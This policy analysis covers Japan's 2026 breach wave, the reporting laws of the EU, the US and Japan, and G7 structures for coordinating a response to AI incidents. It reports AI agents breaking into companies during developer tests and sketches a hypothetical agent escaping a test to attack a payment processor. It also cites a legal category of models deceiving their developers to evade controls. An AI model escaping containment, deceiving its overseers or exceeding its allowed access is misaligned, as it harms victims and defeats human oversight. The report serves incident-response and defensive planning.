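The Commission and its reporting channels received 19,417 breach reports of every kind in fiscal 2025, down from 21,007 the year before, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Logs over 19,000 Personal Data Breaches in FY 2025*, so the wave did not follow a long-running rise in reporting. In April to June 2026 the total rose to 6,101, about 26% above the average of the previous four quarters. Only about 200 of the roughly 1,250 additional reports were of unauthorized access, so reports of other kinds of breach rose too. A general increase of about 26% could explain some of the slow rise, but not a 15-fold one. Public announcements also increased, which shows that the change was not only in how companies filed reports.

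The slow rise seems to have come from more capable attackers, probably using AI, targeting poorly protected systems. In October, attacks on shared suppliers and heightened attention made reports rise much faster than attacks. The ranking of these causes could change if investigators publish more about individual breaches.

### How the government and ruling party responded

The government first focused on issuing warnings and gathering information. On 8 October, officials from the relevant ministries met and agreed to send details of incidents to the National Cybersecurity Office, and the ministries were to warn the industries they oversee. The next day the office told businesses to manage their web systems properly, guard against break-ins through suppliers and protect their data. It also warned that some attackers were posing as people defending against cyberattacks.

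The ruling Liberal Democratic Party held an emergency meeting of its cybersecurity headquarters on the same day. Masaaki Taira, who leads the headquarters, described the situation as an emergency in cyberspace, according to Stanciuc. His description gave the government no additional powers.

On 1 October the government gained a new power, called "access neutralization", to interfere with attackers' tools so that they cannot use them. It comes from a law on active cyber defence that the government had prepared before the wave. The power could disrupt a group that attacks from the same computers for weeks, but it is less useful against a quick theft that the victim notices late. For example, attackers were in Burger King Japan's system from 2 to 7 October, and the company confirmed the leak on 13 October.

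Some of the later measures are more detailed:

- On 28 October the Commission proposed changes to its security guidelines, including multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), fewer accounts with wide powers and a general ban on reusing passwords, according to 日本時事新聞's *個人情報保護委、安全管理の「手法の例示」に多要素認証など追加へ* (2026).
- On 30 October the chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, promised a package of emergency measures.
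- On 5 November the National Cybersecurity Office gave businesses 23 examples of protective measures.
- In early November ScanNetSecurity reported that the government had asked 258 operators of essential services to register their equipment and report incidents.

Most of this is ordinary security advice, much like the Five Eyes' five steps in June. That is sensible if most of the attackers got in through old weaknesses. The Commission's proposals only add to a list of example methods, so a company could probably meet its duties in another way. None of the measures concerns AI model developers, although the office believes attackers are using AI. If the attackers mainly use downloaded models, as Sejiyama suspects, Japan has little to ask of developers anyway, because it is too late to recall those models.

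On 16 October the communications ministry announced a panel on protecting telecommunications data "in the frontier AI era", which will consider technology, company organization and regulation (春夏冬, 2026, *通信事業のデータ保護、総務省が検討会 フロンティアAI時代の規制を議論、来夏めど取りまとめ*). The panel first met on 22 October and expects to finish around the summer of 2027, when the models that criminals use will probably be much better.

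### Did Japan raise the wave at the G7?

It is unclear whether Japan raised the breaches at the G7 meeting on 20 October, but its government did not include them in the points it published afterwards. Hisayuki Fujii, who represented Japan, spoke about risk assessment and information sharing in general terms, according to 春夏冬. Fujii knew about the large leaks at telecommunications companies, because the communications ministry, which Fujii heads, had announced its panel in response to them four days before the meeting.

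The silence may be due to timing, since the National Cybersecurity Office published its paper on the attacks six days after the G7 meeting, and the Commission released its figures two days after that. At the meeting, Fujii could have described a serious problem at home but would have had few public numbers to show the other governments. The ministers may also have discussed the problem privately, which would be consistent with press reports of talks on rapid reporting of AI-related cyberattacks.

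On 9 November, at another meeting on AI security that France hosted, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that advanced AI was creating new security challenges, including its use in cyberattacks and loss of control over it, according to Jiji Press's *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026). She also said that countries had to cooperate because the effects cross borders. The short report does not mention the Japanese breaches.

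## How would rapid reporting of AI-related attacks work across borders?

By early December 2026 the G7 had published no procedure for reporting AI-related attacks from one country to another. 春夏冬's account of the October statement includes a call to share information on incidents but no steps for doing so. For now, companies would have to report an attack to their own authorities under national law, and those authorities would have to warn other countries through whatever contacts they have abroad. Reporting under these laws is fairly quick for companies that suffer a break-in and slower for AI developers. Of the main laws in the EU, the United States and Japan, only the EU's network security rules clearly require an authority to inform other countries, and that duty covers only other EU members.

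### From break-in to warning

Rapid reporting requires five steps: detecting the attack, working out whether AI played a part, notifying an authority, warning other countries and getting someone there to act on the warning.

Victims normally have to detect attacks themselves, which can take days or months. Burger King Japan confirmed its October leak six days after the attackers had left. When Claude models broke into real companies during Anthropic's tests, the first two victims that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins.

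It is harder to tell whether an attacker used AI. Thousands of login attempts a minute could come from an AI agent or an ordinary scanning program. Malicious software that changes every time a security product blocks it is a better clue, but a skilled person could be rewriting it by hand.

The best evidence is usually in the AI developer's usage logs, which show what a customer asked a model to do and when. If those logs show an agent probing a server at 02:14 and the server's log records the same probe, the match is close to conclusive. But the victim doesn't know which developer to ask, and the developer may not notice the attack among millions of sessions. If the attacker runs a downloaded model on private computers, as may have happened in many of the Japanese attacks, no developer has logs of it.

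The victim, the AI developer and the government can each see only part of an attack. The victim knows what happened on its network, and the developer knows what the model did. The government may know who was behind it, for example if an intelligence agency knows who rents the attacking computers or has seen the same group prepare an attack elsewhere.

In the July break-in at Hugging Face, the company had found the intruders and OpenAI had its agents' records, but nine days passed before OpenAI's staff connected the two. Both companies are American and OpenAI had strong reason to want an answer, so making that connection could take longer across borders or when a company has less reason to investigate.

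The law covers notifying an authority better than it covers the later steps. The authority then has to decide whether to warn anyone abroad, usually with no deadline. A foreign hospital that receives a warning can act on a list of the attackers' addresses, a description of the flaw they exploited or a sample of their software, but it can do little with the news that criminals are using AI. Most of those details would help just as much if the attack hadn't involved AI.

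### Who has to report, and how fast

Some of the main laws apply to AI developers, and the others apply to any company that suffers a break-in, whether or not the attacker used AI.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
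| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Developers that signed it | Serious harm to which the model led or probably led | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | As above |
| EU network security directive (NIS2) | Essential and important services, including cloud providers | Significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller report in 72 | National response team or authority |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police |
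| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| US critical infrastructure rule (CIRCIA, not final on 10 November) | Critical infrastructure operators | Substantial incident, or ransom payment | 72 hours, or 24 for a payment | Federal cybersecurity agency, CISA |
| Japan's data protection law | Businesses that hold personal data | Actual or suspected leak | 3 to 5 days for the first report | Personal Information Protection Commission |
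| Japan's active cyber defence law | Operators of essential services that the government has designated | Attack on important computer systems | Set in ministerial rules | The sector's minister and the prime minister |

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets reporting deadlines in days, which the AI Act itself does not. A developer that signs the code has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It then sends an update at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A developer may refuse to sign and show that it complies with the Act in another way, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission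 has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026.

The five days begin when the developer learns that its model was involved, or has good reason to suspect it. OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July. If the code's deadline applied to a test of that kind, it would have run until 25 July, two weeks after the break-in. (OpenAI in fact disclosed its part on 21 July.)

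A deadline that starts when a developer learns of an incident could reward developers for not looking for incidents. Under the code, developers should therefore follow police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and give users and outsiders a way to report. A near miss does not start the deadline, but the developer may have to update its Model Report, where it explains to the AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable.

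NIS2 is faster because the first report requires very little information. Within 24 hours, a cloud provider has to report only that a significant incident has happened, whether it suspects a malicious act, and whether other countries may be affected. It has to report the severity and any technical traces within 72 hours, and submit a final report about a month later. If the incident concerns two or more EU countries, the authority that receives the report has to inform the other affected countries and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. NIS2 is a directive, so companies follow each country's own law implementing it. France was among the many EU members that missed the October 2024 deadline for adopting one.

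California's threshold for reporting is much higher. SB 53 covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control over a model that leads to death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

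According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, a risk counts as catastrophic if it would kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The theft of two million customer records would seldom meet that threshold, even if a frontier model carried out the entire attack.

New York's RAISE Act copies much of California's law but sets a shorter reporting deadline. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, gives the deadlines as 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, but it takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it created no duty to report during the autumn's attacks.

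The federal rule for critical infrastructure has taken even longer. Congress passed the underlying act, CIRCIA, in 2022. In July 2026, CISA still expected to finish the rule by September, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). On 10 November, the rule was waiting for a White House review, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026).

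Companies in Japan have three to five days to report a leak of personal data after discovering it, according to *Double Trouble*. The active cyber defence law adds reports from designated operators of essential services, but the government asked only 258 of them to take part. Most of the companies that lost data in October were shops, apps and websites, which are more likely to fall under the data protection law alone. Under that law, the regulator is mainly concerned with the people whose data was stolen, so it needs to know how many there are and what the thieves took more than how a company in another country could stop the same attack.

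The required contents of the reports differ at least as much as the deadlines. California requires a developer to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" and whether the company was using the model internally, according to the law's text on the legal website Counsel Stack. New York requires the same four items, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A developer could meet both requirements in a paragraph that would be no help to a defender. The EU code requires the chain of events, the harm, the victims, the developer's response and any recommendations to the authorities, which come closest to a usable warning.

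### A hypothetical breach, hour by hour

The following case is invented. A cloud company in Osaka stores customer records for 400 small businesses in Japan, France and California. One of them is the six-person travel agency, this time in Lyon. The cloud company's EU representative is in Paris, and Japan's government has not designated the company as an essential service. A criminal with a paid account at a Californian AI developer uses an agent to search the company's systems. The agent combines two minor flaws and copies the databases overnight.

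Hour 0 is the moment when the cloud company's staff confirm that somebody has copied the data. The developer has signed the EU code.

| Time | What happens | Who has to hear of it | Who does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours 0–6 | The cloud company blocks the intruder and starts calling customers | The 400 businesses | Other cloud companies with the same flaws |
| Hour 24 | NIS2 early warning falls due | French cyber authority, which informs any other EU countries affected | Japan and the United States |
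| Hour 36 | Investigators find signs of an AI agent | Nobody | The AI developer, every government |
| Hours 72–78 | Fuller NIS2 report; the travel agency reports its own leak | French cyber authority and data protection authority | Japan and the United States |
| Hours 72–120 | First reports fall due in Japan | Japan's data protection commission | Other G7 governments |
| Hour 130 | The developer finds the account and closes it | Nobody yet | Governments and other victims |
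| Hour 250 | The code's five days end | EU AI Office | Japan and the United States |
| Day 30 | California's deadline for telling residents about a breach | Affected Californians | – |

The travel agency's deadline is hour 78 because EU data protection law gives a business 72 hours to report a leak after learning of it, and the cloud company rang at hour 6. The agency has to report unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. In Japan, the cloud company can either report to the commission itself or tell its customers, who then have to report. In California, a company that holds data for another business must tell that business immediately. Under a 2025 amendment, the business then has 30 days to notify the people affected. If there are more than 500 of them, it must also send the state's attorney general a copy of the notice within a further 15 days.

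French officials would have to hear about an attack on a company in Osaka within 24 hours, up to four days before Japan's own regulator. NIS2 does not oblige them to call the Japanese authorities. They might do so anyway, because national response teams know each other and many belong to FIRST, their worldwide association. But that would depend on a duty officer in Paris thinking to call, and on the cloud company not assuming that the Japanese authorities already knew.

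At hour 36 the investigators learn that an AI agent probably carried out the attack, but this starts no reporting deadline. The cloud company has no duty to report the use of AI as such. The AI developer does have reporting duties, but it doesn't yet know that its system was used. In this version, it finds the account at hour 130 because the investigators have published the attackers' addresses and its security team recognizes one. If the investigators had sent the addresses to the five or six largest developers at hour 36, one of them might have closed the account by hour 48. The criminal would then have had about three days less to try the same two flaws elsewhere.

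The developer's report to the AI Office contains the clearest account of what the model did, but it arrives at hour 250, more than ten days after the discovery. The AI Office may share the report with EU members, but it has no published G7 route for sending it to Japan.

In California, the developer does not even have to report the attack under SB 53, because it has killed nobody and cost far less than $1 billion. If a worse attack were reported, the law would let the Office of Emergency Services send the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it does not list any foreign authority as a recipient. The federal government could choose to pass the report on to other countries.

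The case assumes conditions that favor the defenders, because the cloud company notices the theft quickly and the attacker uses a model whose developer keeps logs. If the attacker used a downloaded model, the rows for hours 130 and 250 would disappear. The intruder in one of Anthropic's September cases took over a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, and the shortest legal reporting deadline is eight times as long. A quick warning can still help protect later victims of an attack like that, though no reporting law can save the first.

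If the company instead ran power stations in California, it would have to report the attack to CISA within 72 hours once CIRCIA's rule takes effect. If Japan had designated it as an essential service, the minister responsible for it and the prime minister would also learn of the attack. In both cases a national government would know more, but a foreign government would still depend on that government to share the information voluntarily.

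Japan and France do discuss AI security, as in the November dialogue that 日本時事新聞 reported, but officials who meet every year or two to discuss policy are no substitute for a duty desk. A G7 procedure would need a contact in each country who answers at night, and a rule on when to call. (Which G7 body should receive the calls is a separate question.)

### Why companies and governments hold back

A short message at hour 36 would take almost no effort to send, but companies and officials have reasons, some of them good, to keep quiet.

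Developers worry about trade secrets. A full account of how a model helped with an attack may show competitors and criminals how its safeguards work. California deals with this by keeping the reports from the public. CalMatters (2025) reported that nobody can obtain them through a records request, and that even lawmakers' copies may leave out what companies call trade secrets. Officials who pass a report on must also "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and to the developer's own security. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary without names, which may show trends but comes far too late to warn anyone.

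A better option would be for G7 warnings to follow the EU code's staged reporting, though the code may not have been written with foreign governments in mind. Under the code, the first report covers the basic facts and the developer's response. The root cause analysis, with the prompts, the model's outputs and the failures of its safeguards, can come later. A hospital in Lyon needs the attackers' addresses and a description of the flaw, but not details of how a San Francisco developer's classifier works.

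*Liability* worries victims and developers, since a report may be used as evidence in a lawsuit or prompt an investigation. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, the European Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the firm is not sure that this will hold in practice. In the United States, a 2015 law protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. Geller's (2026) *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* reports that in early November, associations of infrastructure operators urged Congress to renew it for another ten years, citing AI threats as a reason for urgency.

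Both protections are national or regional, so a frank report that a developer files in Brussels may be used against it in a Californian court. Governments could reduce this risk by agreeing not to use a foreign warning as evidence against the company that supplied it. Regulators may object, with some justification, that a company should not escape a fine simply by confessing quickly. A compromise would protect the warning but leave regulators free to find the same facts on their own.

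*Classified information* is mainly a problem for governments. An agency may know who is behind an attack because it is reading the attackers' messages, and a detailed warning could reveal this to them. Agencies often solve this by writing a second version that leaves out the source. Response teams also mark messages with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels that show how widely the recipient may share them. These methods work for technical traces but less well for naming a foreign state as the attacker, because partners may not believe the claim without the evidence.

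Only three of the G7's seven countries belong to the Five Eyes. Japan, which does not, has been building its own links. After it passed the active cyber defence law, its officials compared strategies with Australian officials, including some from the Australian cyber security centre, according to Digital Watch's *Japan and Australia deepen cybersecurity cooperation through policy dialogue*. A warning can pass from country to country through such links, but each step takes time and may lose some detail.

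*False alarms* are another problem. In the first half of October, Japan's data protection commission received 52 reports of unauthorized access a day. If Japan had forwarded each one to the six other G7 countries and the EU, it would have sent more than 360 messages a day, many of them about the same few attacks. The recipients would soon have stopped reading them. A threshold would reduce the number, for example by limiting alerts to attacks that use a new method, threaten several countries or hit an essential service. Authorities would also have to group reports by attack before sending them.

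An early warning will sometimes be wrong, especially about the role of AI. Existing laws partly allow for this. Developers in California may amend a report, and those that follow the EU code can leave gaps in the first version as long as they say so. A G7 message could likewise separate what the sender has confirmed from what it suspects. A developer could start searching its logs after a message marked "AI use suspected, unconfirmed", but a government considering sanctions should wait for confirmation.

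Practice would help with most of these problems. *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in October the G7's finance ministers approved "tabletop" drills on frontier AI, in which officials talk through an imaginary attack on banks. The digital and cybersecurity officials could hold a similar drill, using a case like the one in Osaka and timing each handover. This would quickly show which officials don't have each other's telephone numbers.

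The loss of evidence gets less attention than it should. According to act legal, information that points to an incident is often scattered, and systems may overwrite it before anyone knows it matters. The EU code requires developers to keep what they gather about serious incidents for at least five years, but that helps only with incidents they have already recognized. If a Japanese victim asks about an attack from three months earlier, a developer may have deleted the relevant sessions, possibly for good privacy reasons. A reporting procedure could include a request to preserve logs while the authorities settle whether they may read them.

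### One attack, several definitions

The authorities involved in the Osaka case would not agree on whether an AI incident had occurred. Japan's data protection commission would treat it as a leak, whether or not AI was involved. The French cyber authority would treat it as a significant incident if the damage or disruption was large enough. It would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU code. It would not count as a critical safety incident in California.

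Duplicate reports are a related burden. Even within the United States, one attack on a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, "each with its own clock and definition", according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, has said that officials paid a lot of attention to fitting CIRCIA's rule into existing requirements, Federal News Network reports in *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). California can let developers follow a federal rule instead of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict, but it has no such option for a report to the EU. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point where companies could meet several EU reporting duties at once.

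The OECD has come closest to a common set of definitions. In 2024 it defined an AI *incident* as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. It classes events that could plausibly lead to such harm, including near misses, as AI *hazards*. The Osaka theft is an incident under this definition because a criminal's use of AI led to the harm. If the cloud company had blocked the agent in time, the attempt would have been a hazard.

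In February 2025 the OECD followed this with a common reporting framework of 29 criteria. They describe the event, the kind and severity of the harm, the people affected, the AI system and the setting in which someone used it. A country can keep its own law and deadlines and still record the answers in the same way, which is roughly what the G7 ministers meant in October by a "convergent" approach. With comparable records, Japan could check whether its own jump in attacks had a parallel in France. (The Hiroshima questionnaire, which the OECD also hosts, is different because developers use it to describe their policies, not particular incidents.)

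The European Commission aims to align with the OECD framework "wherever possible", according to its draft guidelines on serious incidents, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE* (2025). But the draft covers only Article 73 of the AI Act, which applies to high-risk AI systems such as those that sort job applications. The relevant duty for the Osaka case is in Article 55, which applies to developers of general-purpose models, so the alignment is still missing for the attacks that worried the G7 ministers.

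The framework is also better suited to learning from attacks than to warning other countries about them. Nobody can answer 29 questions about an attack 36 hours in, and most of the answers would not help another country defend itself. Cybersecurity already has a better vocabulary for warnings. Mascellino reports that CISA has added details from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, to its reporting form. Defenders in many countries use this catalogue, so a Japanese analyst could understand an American entry with little explanation.

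A G7 procedure could combine the two. The first message would have perhaps six items: what happened, when, which methods and traces the victim found, how likely it is that AI played a part, how far the recipient may pass the message on, and whom to call. The sender would complete the OECD's longer form weeks later, once the facts were clearer. The OECD's working party on AI governance, which the October statement lists among the bodies whose work members could draw on, could draft both forms without any new organization.

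## Who would coordinate the G7's response to a serious AI incident?

Nobody in the G7 is currently responsible for coordinating the response to a serious AI incident. In a footnote to the October statement, France listed four existing groups that would each handle part of one. Members also considered a high-level group to connect these groups, but they did not decide to create it, and it is unclear whether they have done so since. The finance ministers have approved drills, the foreign ministers have issued their own text, and a few members have been working in pairs.

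### The four existing groups

| Group | Who sits in it | Work on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Digital and technology working group | Probably officials from digital ministries | Talks on comparing AI risk assessments |
| Cybersecurity working group | National cybersecurity agencies and centres | A declaration on AI risks, and a list of what AI systems contain |
| Cyber Expert Group (finance track) | Cyber specialists from finance ministries, central banks and financial supervisors | A statement on AI and cybersecurity in finance |
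| Ise-Shima Cyber Group (foreign affairs track) | Probably diplomats | Little that is public |

The entries marked "probably" are inferences, because the footnote, as 春夏冬 reports it, does not describe the members of those two groups.

Digital ministries tend to know the AI developers, and some oversee the public bodies that test models, as Britain's technology ministry oversees the AI Security Institute. These ties would be useful in an incident. But the digital group's main project on risk is the talks that the ministers announced in May, which are policy work that can take years, and a digital ministry seldom has anyone on duty at night.

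The *cybersecurity working group* is the closest thing the G7 has to an emergency service, since its national agencies deal with attacks every day. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, hosted the group's meeting in Paris on 27 May, two days before the digital ministers met there. The agencies and centres jointly issued the resulting declaration, according to ANSSI (2026). In it, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) made AI one of four priorities, alongside telecommunications, small firms and encryption that can withstand quantum computers. The agencies were concerned about attackers who use AI and those who target it, for example by tampering with a model or stealing data from it. Most of their advice was to apply basic security everywhere and fix the most critical flaws first.

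The same group has produced one of the G7's few practical tools for an incident. Germany and Italy negotiated a set of minimum contents for an AI system's "software bill of materials" (a list of the components inside a product), and the group published the set in mid-May. If a flaw turns up in a component that many AI agents use, a supplier with such a list can look it up in minutes and warn its customers, including the six-person travel agency, while a supplier without one may have to search its products for days.

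The G7 Cyber Expert Group covers only finance, but some of its members supervise banks and can tell them what to do. In a September 2025 statement, the group encouraged governments to work with companies and academics on the cybersecurity risks of AI, including AI agents (G7 Cyber Expert Group, 2025).

G7 leaders agreed to set up the Ise-Shima Cyber Group at their 2016 summit in Ise-Shima, Japan. Foreign ministries deal with the political side of cyberattacks, such as whether to publicly accuse another state and what to do next. The group publishes very little, so any work it has done on AI is hard to judge.

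France specified that the last two groups belong to their tracks "under the French presidency". Another presidency could presumably place them elsewhere, which would make it harder to find the right office quickly.

### One incident, four groups

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent escapes from a developer's test in California on a Friday evening and breaks into a company that processes card payments for banks in Germany, Italy and Canada. Payments start to fail. Nobody outside the developer knows about the test, and one intelligence agency suspects a hostile state.

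| Task | Who could do it | G7 group |
|---|---|---|
| Find the agent on the victim's network and share its traces | National cybersecurity agencies | Cybersecurity working group |
| Decide whether banks should disconnect | Central banks and supervisors | Cyber Expert Group |
| Reach the developer and have it stop the agent | US authorities, perhaps with a testing institute | Digital and technology working group, at best |
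| Check whether a state is responsible before anyone accuses it | Intelligence agencies and foreign ministries | Ise-Shima Cyber Group |
| Settle which task comes first | Heads of government or their staff | None |

The tasks can conflict. Cybersecurity staff may want to watch the agent for a few hours to learn how it got in, while bank supervisors want to cut the payment company off at once. A foreign ministry may be drafting an accusation when the developer's logs already show that no state was involved. Even if all four groups do their own work well, the members could still act against each other.

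The four groups are least suited to handling incidents caused by unintended AI behaviour. In May the cybersecurity agencies wrote about people who attack with AI or attack AI systems, and the foreign ministers' November text is also about malicious actors. The October chair's statement covers models that do harm without anyone intending it, but it came from the digital track, which has no response teams. A cybersecurity agency would probably respond to any break-in, whether a person or an AI system was behind it. But when an agent does damage with passwords its owner gave it, like the one that paid the travel agency's disputed invoices, the incident may not look like a break-in.

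Responding to biological misuse would pose a similar problem. The chair named it as a risk in October, but none of the four groups is specifically for health officials or police. France's seven tracks for 2026 include home affairs but not health. In such an emergency, governments would have to find the right people outside the listed groups.

### What the high-level group would be for

According to the October statement, the high-level group would connect the G7's tracks, including in a serious and fast-moving emergency. The word "including" suggests that the group would also work outside emergencies, for example by telling the finance track what the digital track is doing. It would build on the existing groups rather than replace them.

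春夏冬's account does not specify the group's members, its chair, who could call a meeting, or whether the group could make decisions or only exchange news. Those details matter more than the group's rank. A group that meets twice a year would be useless in the card payments case, however senior its members.

On 14 November, 日本時事新聞 still described the high-level group as an option, and the paper's summary of the foreign ministers' declaration, published the same day, does not mention the group. Governments may have set it up without announcing it, but that would be odd because national agencies need to know how to reach it.

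### Canada's "technology stability board"

On 22 September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed with G7 counterparts an international organization that would have a different job. He called it a "technology stability board" and said it would evaluate AI models before their release, according to BNN Bloomberg. A week earlier, Prime Minister Mark Carney had said that a global body like the Financial Stability Board would make sense.

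The Financial Stability Board brings together finance ministries, central banks and supervisors from the large economies. It monitors risks to the whole financial system and recommends rules, which its members apply at home. Carney chaired it from 2011 to 2018. It does not inspect banks' new products before they go on sale, whereas Solomon's board would do roughly that for AI models. This is closer to how a medicines regulator works and requires much more access to companies. The two Canadian descriptions may therefore refer to somewhat different bodies, or the Canadian government may not have settled the design by September.

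| | High-level group | Technology stability board |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Connect the G7's tracks | Evaluate models before release |
| When it would help most | During an incident | Before one |
| What it would need | Senior officials who answer quickly | Technical staff and access to unreleased models |
| Public supporters | No member by name | Canada |
| Last known status | An option | A proposal |

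Solomon had talked to other governments about the board, but the September report does not name any that supported it. The joint statement on AI security that Canada and Britain issued on 13 October does not mention the board.

The ministers seem to have set the board aside at the October meeting, since France preferred to build on existing institutions. They did discuss the stage before a model's release, which interests Solomon, but they focused on steps developers could take themselves. The high-level group's purpose is so different from that of the Canadian idea that the group more likely had another origin, perhaps among officials who had noticed how many G7 groups were working on the same subject. It could still be a smaller version of the Canadian idea that everyone found easier to accept.

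The high-level group would be far cheaper and quicker to create than a board, but it would not make a dangerous model any less likely to reach the market. A board could reduce that risk, but only if developers gave it access. Most of the leading developers are American, so the board would need the US government's agreement.

### Drills for the finance ministers

The finance track has done more than the others to prepare for an emergency. By 16 October, four days before the digital ministers met, the finance ministers had approved their "tabletop" drills on frontier AI, following up on a task the leaders gave them at Evian. Sellers compared the scenarios to the cyber catastrophes that insurers have spent years modelling. Those models usually cover a single failure that hits many companies at once, such as an outage at a large cloud provider, because that could bankrupt an insurer. Japan's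 wave of breaches at shared suppliers was a mild example of such a failure.

How much the rest of the G7 learns from the drills depends on who takes part. If only financial officials do, they will learn whether the Bank of England can reach the Bank of Japan overnight, but not whether either bank can reach an AI developer's security team or whether a cybersecurity agency would tell them what it had found. Inviting one official from each of the other three groups would take little effort and would test the links that the high-level group is supposed to provide.

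### The foreign ministers' text

Three weeks after the October meeting, the G7 Foreign Ministers (2026) dealt with frontier AI in a joint declaration, which is a stronger form of text than the chair's statement from the digital track.

The content is narrower. According to 日本時事新聞, the ministers recognized the scientific and economic opportunities of frontier models and warned that states and other malicious actors could misuse them for cyberattacks and crime, or to acquire or improve chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive capabilities. The October list did not include nuclear and explosive capabilities, which the ministers may have included here because diplomats are used to the full set from arms control. Haberler's *G7 dışişleri bakanları Paris'te yapay zeka yönetişiminde güvenliğin altını çizdi* (2026) adds that the ministers stressed stronger security in AI governance.

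Neither account mentions unintended harm from AI models or a procedure for handling incidents. The ministers planned to continue their discussions through the Hiroshima AI Process and other forums, though the Hiroshima process has no role in an emergency.

In the same declaration, the ministers were more practical about satellites, encouraging members to share information about accidents that affect satellite networks and to cooperate on exercises for restoring service. Nothing similar appears in 日本時事新聞's summary of the passage on AI, though the same approach could easily be applied there.

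The foreign ministers' track is suited to agreeing joint positions on other states. In late October the FBI blamed North Korea for the theft of about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. On 9 November the ministers called for coordinated responses to North Korean cyberattacks, according to Jiji Press's *G7 Foreign Chiefs Vow to Cooperate over N. Korea's Cyberattacks* (2026), which does not mention AI. A delay of a week or two is reasonable for a joint position, but far too long for stopping an ongoing attack.

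### Members working in pairs

Canada and Britain have the more substantial of the two bilateral arrangements from this autumn. They first agreed to work together on the science of AI safety in May 2024 and renewed the partnership in London on 13 October. As Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada describes it, the two governments will:

- share information on the risks and abilities of frontier models, using Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports
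- hold regular exchanges on how to test models, and explore coordinated tests and swapping staff
- work on security standards that each can recognize

This could help a great deal in an incident, because staff at the two countries' AI institutes would already know each other. It also shows that the most sensitive information is likely to go first to the G7's Five Eyes members, which are these two countries and the United States.

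Japan and France achieved much less on 5 November. Japanese officials described the progress of the Hiroshima AI Process and their own work on AI security. French officials described their efforts to make AI reliable and presented the results of the G7 digital ministers' meetings, which Japan had attended. The two sides announced no agreement or joint project, according to 日本時事新聞. This round took place about a year later than planned, and the next is due in 2027.

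Still, the talks' emphasis has shifted, as the agenda item changed from "AI" in December 2024 to "AI security" this time. Japan's communications ministry said it wanted to make cooperation with France more concrete, and a shared list of emergency contacts would be an easy first step.

Two members can act faster than all eight participants, and they can share secrets that neither would give to the whole group. But seven countries and the EU make 28 possible pairs. If a serious incident hit several members, each government would repeat the same news in several conversations, and the members with the fewest bilateral arrangements would hear it last.

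### The case for and against a new group

The best argument for the high-level group is that an event like the card payments incident raises questions that none of the four existing groups can settle alone. Somebody has to decide whether to watch an intruder or cut it off, and make sure that no foreign ministry blames a state for what was really a failed test. Senior officials can also commit their governments, but a technical expert usually has to ask first.

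A new group would also help each government coordinate internally. 春夏冬 points out that Japan would have to settle in advance how its ministries work together if it wanted to join the discussions early, because the four groups involve different parts of the administration. The same is probably true of most members. Having to name one person for the G7 would force each government to decide who is in charge at home, which may be the greatest benefit.

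However, the people who know most about an attack already have their own contacts, and another layer of coordination could slow them down. The high-level group would do harm if, for example, a French analyst had to brief a senior official in Paris before calling a colleague in Tokyo. The leaders' sherpas already work across every track and would call each other in a real crisis anyway. But they also have every other issue to deal with, and few of them would know what to ask an AI developer.

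The G7 also has no permanent staff, so a group that depends on the presidency for its meetings could fade after a year. But in 2018 the leaders created a Rapid Response Mechanism against foreign threats to democracy, and Canada has run its secretariat ever since, regardless of which country holds the presidency. The members also have a platform for coordinating their response to economic coercion, which the foreign ministers endorsed again in November. A standing arrangement is therefore possible without a treaty or a new headquarters.

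A small high-level group seems worth having if its job stays narrow. It should decide who leads when an incident involves more than one track, while the cybersecurity agencies exchange technical details without ever having to wait for it. One member could keep the contact list permanently. A larger group with its own programme of meetings and statements would mostly duplicate the other four.

### What the United States inherits

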